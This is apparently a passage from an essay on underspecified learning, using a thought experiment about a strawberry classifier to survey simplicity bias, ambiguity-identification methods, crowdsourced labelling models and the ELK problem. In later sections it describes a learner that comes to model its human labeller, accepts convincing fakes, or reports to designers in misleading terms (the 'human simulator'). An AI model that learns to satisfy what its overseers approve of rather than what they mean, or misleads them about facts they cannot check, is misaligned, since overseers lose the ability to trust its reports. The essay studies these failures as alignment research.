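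In *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021), for example, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues made images from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a small photograph of an object. Each block was enough to predict the label. They trained 32 networks with different seeds, repeated this five times, and tested each network on images in which only one block was informative. The table gives the accuracy of the best of the 32 on each test, averaged over the five repeats. Guessing would give 50%.

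| Informative block in the test | Best of 32 networks trained with all four blocks informative | Network trained with only this block informative |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 77.4% |
| Photograph of an object | 50.1% | 68.7% |

The last column shows that the same kind of network could learn from any of the blocks. When all four were informative, every network learned to use only the digit. If the designers had wanted a clothing classifier, all 160 networks would have failed, and comparing them with one another would not have revealed the failure.

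Trying different architectures may not help. In another experiment in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image-recognition architectures all relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to use the photographs. Combining the predictions of independently trained networks didn't help in the paper's experiments either, because the networks all ignored the same features.

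A pipeline that only ever returns "button pressed" does not "return many distinct predictors", so on a strict reading of the definition it isn't underspecified, however badly it fails. D'Amour and Heller also describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. That description covers the strawberry learner, because its designers require it to reject plastic strawberries and nothing in the training or validation enforces this. The worst-case floor on its error also applies, whether or not different seeds produce the same predictor.

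Suppose an engineer trains a hundred networks in the strawberry room and all of them accept the plastic strawberry. The failure could be structural, because User2 accepted fakes during training, or it could come from a bias the networks share. The agreement suggests that another network from the same pipeline will probably accept it too, but it doesn't show whether the networks have learned the right concept.

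People who use language models to write code can make a similar mistake when they ask one model the same question several times. Here the prompt is underspecified instead of the pipeline, and the repeated answers come from one trained model instead of repeated training runs. Some tools ask the user a clarifying question only if the model's answers differ. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows how this can fail. One task was to find the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text, but the prompt didn't define "largest" for such a mixture. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of either kind, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number.

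Richter and Papadakis also tested three models on simple programming tasks with descriptions made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For 23–55% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten generated programs behaved the same way in the tests and were wrong. Generating more programs would sometimes reveal another reading of the description. By the calculation used earlier for rare windowsill strawberries, an engineer needs about 300 programs that behave the same way to be 95% confident that any other reading has less than a 1% chance of appearing. Even then, the reading that all the programs follow could be wrong.

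Comparing different models is more informative. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites measurements on short programming tasks with ambiguity added, in which two programs from the same model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, while two from different models did so on 57%. But the four image-recognition architectures were also different models, and all four classified images by the digit.

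## What extra information can settle the choice

The strawberry room and the button factory produce the same training data, so no learner can learn the intended concept in both from that data alone. Extra information can settle the choice only if it would have been different in the other project. More labels on ordinary fruit would be the same in both, so they don't help, and neither does training another hundred networks on them. The label on a plastic strawberry may differ between the projects, depending on who supplies it.

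### Questions on which the candidates disagree

In the two-fact version of the strawberry room, four rules survived training. Two more cases are enough to tell them apart.

| Surviving rule | Plastic strawberry, button pressed | Real strawberry, button jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | negative | positive |
| Button pressed | positive | negative |
| Positive only if both hold | negative | negative |
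| Positive if either holds | positive | positive |

No two rows match, so the two answers pick out one rule. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that separating $C$ candidates with yes-or-no answers takes at least $\log_2 C$ questions in the worst case, so the four rules here require at least $\log_2 4 = 2$.

If the answers come from the button, the plastic strawberry is positive and the real one is negative, which selects "button pressed" in both projects. Designers who know that one strawberry is plastic and that the button is jammed would give the opposite answers. The factory's owners, knowing the same facts, would give the same answers as the button. So the answers have to come from people who know the facts of each case and what the project is for.

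Khanzadeh and colleagues give a procedure for this kind of questioning. The experimenter starts with all the candidates that fit the data and finds a change to the situation, within a cost limit, for which two of them predict different results. The experimenter then makes the change, records the result and discards the candidates that predicted something else. These steps repeat until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted change. If the truth was among the candidates at the start, all the remaining ones are guaranteed to match it on every permitted change, including untried ones.

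They tested it on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer, which selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The label is positive if the selected digit is 5 or more. In training, small digits were close to green and large ones close to red, so a rule based only on color gave the same labels as one based on shape. Networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. But when the experimenters edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 26% of the edits, the same rate as the color rule's. Giving one training digit in ten a random hue reduced the networks' rate to 3%.

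The experimenters then used the procedure to find out what individual networks had learned. They recoloured or swapped digits in an image and recorded the network's output. For 15 networks of a kind that the candidates could describe, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 changes per image, about an eighth as many as when changes were chosen at random. The certificate was correct whenever the candidates included what the network had actually learned.

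The answers in this experiment came from the network under examination, so a certificate shows which rule the network follows near a given image, not which rule the designers wanted. The strawberry designers could still use certificates to find out before deployment, without User2's help, that their network accepts fakes.

The guarantee fails if none of the candidates is correct. In three further networks, every candidate assumed that a particular internal unit carried the reading of the pointer digit, but the network used a separate route. Setting that unit by hand therefore had no effect, although every candidate predicted one. The procedure only tries changes for which the candidates predict different results, so it never tested their shared mistake. At the higher resource limit, 97% of the runs that allowed changes to internal units ended with a false certificate.

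The procedure's output does not reveal this. Khanzadeh and colleagues recommend a separate round of random checks. Twenty of these checks exposed 69% of the false certificates. By the earlier calculation for rare windowsill strawberries, an experimenter needs about 60 checks for a 95% chance of catching a mistake that affects 5% of the permitted changes.

### Producing several concepts from the same data

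Ordinary training returns only one predictor, so somebody has to supply the list of candidate concepts. In the tank fable, a person looking at the photographs might notice that "tank", "sunny day" and "bright picture" all fit the labels, and ask which one the army meant. Researchers use the term "ambiguity identification" for the corresponding machine task, in which a system has to detect that the examples support more than one plausible concept and refer the choice to a person.

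This differs from the more familiar problem of finding a concept's exact boundary with as few questions as possible. Suppose the tank detector uses only brightness and asks a person about new pictures to find out how bright a picture must be. It might generate meaningless patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The person answers each time that there is no tank, so the detector learns to count only very bright pictures, which makes the wrong concept more precise. A tank under a cloudy sky would have been a much better question, but a learner that considers only brightness has no basis for choosing it.

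The HappyFaces benchmark tests whether a program can learn both concepts. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has the word "SAD". The program also gets unlabelled images, some of which pair a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It must return two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. A person can then choose between them by labelling a single image on which they disagree.

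The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations. A program that returned the word classifier twice would score 75%, since it would get every word and half the expressions right. The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images where the face and the word conflict. The best method reported at the benchmark's release scored 92.5% with a mix rate of 10%.

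The unlabelled images show which combinations can occur. A simple approach is to sort them into four groups by appearance. The labels determine the class of two groups, the happy faces marked "HAPPY" and the sad ones marked "SAD". Each of the other two groups could belong to either class, which leaves four possible rules: follow the face, follow the word, require both, or accept either. These correspond to the four rules in the strawberry room. With a third confounded feature, such as a hat on every smiling person, there would be eight groups and many more rules.

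*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents DivDis, a method that finds such rules by training one neural network with several output layers, or heads. Each head has to label the training examples correctly, and a penalty pushes the heads' answers on unlabelled examples towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would work less well, because two heads could rely on the same feature and still give opposite answers on every unlabelled example.

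The penalty is the mutual information between two heads, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. If one head follows the face and the other follows the word, and both classes are equally common, a mix rate of $m$ gives

$$I = 1 - H(m) \text{ bits},$$

where $H(m)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $m$. At a mix rate of 50% this is zero, so the desired pair of heads satisfies the penalty perfectly. At 10% it is 0.53 bits, and training pushes the heads away from the desired pair towards some other pair that looks more independent. At zero it is 1 bit, the same as for two identical heads. If the unlabelled data are also perfectly confounded, then, the penalty can't tell two concepts from one.

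This fits the HappyFaces results, where DivDis tended to work best at mix rates around 50%. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) uses a "spurious ratio" to describe the same property of a dataset. The ratio is the share of cases where an unwanted rule agrees with the right one. A ratio of 1 is perfect confounding, and at 0.5 knowing the unwanted rule's answer does not help predict the right one's.

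When the unlabelled data do break the correlation, a few extra labels can be enough to settle the choice. Lee and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. DivDis was 82.4% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, while two networks trained independently were 34.8% accurate on theirs. DivDis normally used 16 extra labels to choose between its heads, always for the images on which the heads disagreed most. In another task, which joined digits to pictures of vehicles, one label was enough.

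Lee and colleagues also propose choosing a head without new labels, by looking at a heat map of the pixels each head relies on. For a digit beside a truck, the heat maps highlight different halves of the image. Heat maps would be less helpful for choosing between "strawberry" and "what User2 takes for a strawberry", since both rules depend on the pixels of the object on the pedestal.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train whole models to differ, using each model's input gradient. This is a list of how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. For two models $f_1$ and $f_2$, the penalty is

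$$\cos^2\!\left(\nabla_x f_1(x), \nabla_x f_2(x)\right),$$

which is zero when the two lists are at right angles, so that the models respond to unrelated changes.

The images had the same four informative blocks as in the earlier experiment, where every network used only the digit. When this was the only penalty, the models could satisfy it by relying on different pixels of the digit, and even 1,024 models made only modest use of the other blocks. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty, which discourages sensitivity to changes that natural images rarely show, such as a change in one isolated pixel. With both penalties and some fine-tuning, eight models were enough to cover all four blocks. The best model for each block came within two percentage points of a network trained specifically for that block, or did slightly better.

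The method learned what natural changes look like from unlabelled images in which the four blocks varied separately. These images supplied information missing from the training set, as unlabelled images did in DivDis. The reported accuracies also depend on somebody picking the right model for each test. Teney and colleagues found that choosing a model for tumour images from a new hospital remained a problem without labels from that hospital, though fewer than 1,000 labelled images would probably be enough.

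Both methods can reduce a very large version space to a few concepts that a person can compare, but the final choice still requires a label or judgement from outside the training data. In the strawberry room, the unlabelled pictures would have to include convincing fakes. If User2 labelled the deciding picture, User2 would choose the process concept.

### Asking in words

Yudkowsky suggests that a system should resolve such an ambiguity by describing to its designers either the alternative concepts or a hypothetical case, in enough detail and from enough angles for them to judge it. The system shouldn't test the concepts by building the fake, because the result would depend on the button.

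The learner could ask the designers, "Would a plastic strawberry count if User2 couldn't tell that it was plastic?" The strawberry designers would answer no, and the factory's owners would answer yes. Suppose the learner starts at 9:1 in favour of the process concept and allows for a 1% chance that people misspeak. An answer of "no" is then 99 times as likely from the strawberry designers, so the odds move to 11:1 in favour of "strawberry". Showing User2 such a fake would not have helped the learner choose, because User2 would have pressed in both projects.

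The question states that the strawberry is plastic, so people can judge a fake they couldn't detect themselves. Instructions and meaningful label words have a similar advantage, and they changed how some language models interpreted ambiguous examples.

But the description has to mention the fact that matters. If the system asked about "a red, heart-shaped object with seeds and a green stalk", the designers would probably say yes, for the same reason that User2 pressed the button. A system that writes its own questions must therefore report honestly on things that people can't check. Friedl and colleagues point out that honesty may be especially hard to design for when the questions concern variables hidden from the person asking.

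As with User3's corrections, a learner could treat the conversation as another labelling process and learn the concept "whatever the designers would approve after reading a description". That concept would differ from "strawberry" only when the description misleads the designers or they don't understand it. Such cases are far fewer than those where an object looks like a strawberry, but they may become more common as systems begin to make things that are hard to describe.

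### Several labellers

When the confounding is perfect and the labels are error-free, having a second labeller check User2's labels adds no new information about the choice, because every accurate labeller gives each training example the same label. Other labellers can help only if some fakes get into training and at least one labeller recognises them.

A well-known result makes several unreliable labellers look more powerful than this. Dawid and Skene proposed the underlying model in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from the answers that different people had recorded. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the model as a simplification of reality that has nevertheless been widely used to combine many annotators' answers. Its main assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is fixed, one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's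 more likely.

Let $\mu$ be the share of cases that are truly positive. Labeller $j$ answers yes to a true negative with probability $a_j$ and to a true positive with probability $b_j$. With three labellers there are seven unknowns, $\mu$ and two probabilities per labeller. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the data supply seven independent numbers. With two labellers there are five unknowns and only three independent numbers.

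Matching counts don't guarantee a solution, but Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show how to find one. Write $\delta_j = b_j - a_j$ for how well labeller $j$ separates the classes, and $c_{jk}$ for the covariance between two labellers' answers, which is positive when they tend to agree. Conditional independence gives $c_{jk} = \delta_j \delta_k\, \mu(1-\mu)$, and therefore

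$$\frac{c_{12}\, c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \delta_1^2\, \mu(1-\mu).$$

The left-hand side uses only the labellers' answers. A similar quantity computed from all three labellers' answers together determines $\mu$, except for which class to call positive. Assuming that one particular labeller is better than chance settles that. The average answers then give $a_j$ and $b_j$.

Suppose half of 1,000 cases are real strawberries, and each of three labellers independently errs 10% of the time. With labels coded as 0 or 1, the covariance between any two labellers is 0.16. A statistician with enough cases could use the pattern of agreement to work out that half are positive and that each labeller is 90% accurate, without knowing the right answer for any case. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) extends results of this kind to more than two classes,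 with exceptions for special values of the unknowns.

If 100 of the 500 real strawberries were replaced with plastic ones that look just like them, the labellers would treat the plastic ones as they treated the real ones, so all the frequencies would stay the same. The result of the calculation would still be that half the cases are positive and that each labeller wrongly accepts 10% of negatives. But only 40% of the cases would be strawberries, and each labeller would accept 140 of the 600 others, or 23%.

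The arithmetic is correct. The labellers' answers are independent once we know whether an object looks like a strawberry, but not if we know only whether it is one. The method therefore recovers "looks like a strawberry", along with an accurate estimate of how well people judge it. Adding labellers makes fakes more likely to be accepted. One labeller accepts a plastic strawberry 90% of the time, a majority of three 97% of the time, and a majority of nine 99.9% of the time.

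Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same problem when they don't know for certain which patients or animals are ill. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that tests based on the same biological principle are not conditionally independent. Allowing for this dependence adds unknowns, and the data may then contain too little information for a unique estimate. With three tests, the seven original unknowns already use up all seven independent numbers in the data.

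According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, analysts should ideally use their knowledge of how the tests work to specify which tests are dependent. When nobody knows which tests are dependent, another option is to give the model a prior that favors small dependence terms, which Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) examine in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*. Both approaches use information from outside the test results.

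Shared errors are common among AI systems that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 language inference problems to nine models from seven developers, all since superseded. A model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With $k = 9$ and $\bar{\phi} = 0.391$, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. However many judges of this kind someone adds, the total cannot exceed $1/\bar{\phi}$, or about 2.6.

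All nine models were wrong on 51 problems, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such problem. When the models all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% of a simple majority vote. Choosing models from different developers helped little, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points to shared pretraining data and similar later training as sources of these correlated errors. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

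Kohli estimates that panels of people provide about twice as many independent votes. But that comparison also treats the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so it misses mistakes that most people make, which are the kind that matter for plastic strawberries.

A labeller who judges objects differently would help more than another who judges by sight. Someone who smells the object would disagree with User2 about a plastic strawberry, and the designers could then investigate. This helps only against fakes that look real but don't smell real. If a system later learned to make scented plastic, both labellers would make the same error.

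### Forbidding the learner to model the labeller

Designers could change how the learner ranks possible rules instead of adding data. Yudkowsky sketches an algorithm that builds a causal model of the room, with separate parts for the strawberry, User2 and the button. The designers would have it search for a simple, direct relation between the strawberry and the label that does not pass through its model of User2 or the force on the button.

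A ban on modelling User2 adds information that never goes through User2, namely that the designers care about an earlier link in the causal chain. It also passes the two-project test, since the factory's owners would want the opposite constraint. But the ban still allows concepts such as "grown on a strawberry farm", which come before the strawberry in the chain, and ruling them out requires other evidence.

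Yudkowsky's own objection is that the algorithm may learn the forbidden rule in another form. Even if it is allowed to use only physical properties of the object on the pedestal, and nothing about people, it could learn a complicated property of the object's colour, gloss and outline that holds for exactly the objects that would fool User2. Such a rule effectively contains a model of User2's eyesight, even though it refers only to the object.

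How strongly training favors such a rule depends on the labels. In the earlier example, a disguised model of User2 would save the same 808 bits as an open one. If the labels are perfect, the disguised model saves nothing, and even a mild preference for the plain strawberry rule could keep training from selecting it. The constraint is therefore most promising when the designers have also removed User2's regular errors.

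A preference for simplicity may still favour the human simulator over the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center considers proposals that try to penalise the human simulator by using extra tasks in which a model has to predict people. A reporter that contains a simulation of a person should be useful for those tasks, and training can penalise it for being useful. The counterexample is a scrambled simulator that does badly on the extra tasks and doesn't help other models predict people, because unscrambling it is harder than learning to predict people from scratch. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge directly, the scrambled version can be simpler and faster too, so training would not favour the direct translator.

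Specifying the translator would be safer than forbidding the simulator, but *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that nobody knows how to do direct translation.

Yudkowsky doesn't regard the disguise problem as hopeless, and lists several possible defences:

- the algorithm might recognise when its description of the strawberry starts to include facts that belong to User2;
- strong regularisation might collect everything it infers about User2 in the part of the model reserved for User2;
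- once it had learned the strawberry concept well enough, the designers might fix the complexity of that concept and allow no further growth;
- the causal model might be coarse enough that nobody could hide a model of User2 inside the strawberry without visible effects.

The page gives no experiments for any of these. The limit on complexity is the easiest to picture, but it has an obvious drawback. A learner that stopped at the right moment would be too simple to model User2, but also too simple to model an unfamiliar variety of strawberry. Choosing the right moment would also require examples that separate the two concepts, for the same reason that Burns and colleagues could find the best time to stop training only by checking against correct answers.

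Designers can also leave the choice open and keep the system away from cases where the candidate concepts disagree. Yudkowsky calls this approach conservatism. The system achieves its goal while staying as close as possible to the positive examples from training. If User1 always bought strawberries from a supermarket, the system buys the same brand from the same supermarket. That purchase satisfies every concept on the original list, including the one the designers meant.

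Conservatism, however, needs a measure of closeness to the training examples. If the measure compares only pictures, a convincing plastic strawberry is very close to them, so the measure also has to include where the object came from. But including origin also counts against a real strawberry from the windowsill, and a system that follows the measure strictly has no acceptable plan when the supermarket sells out.
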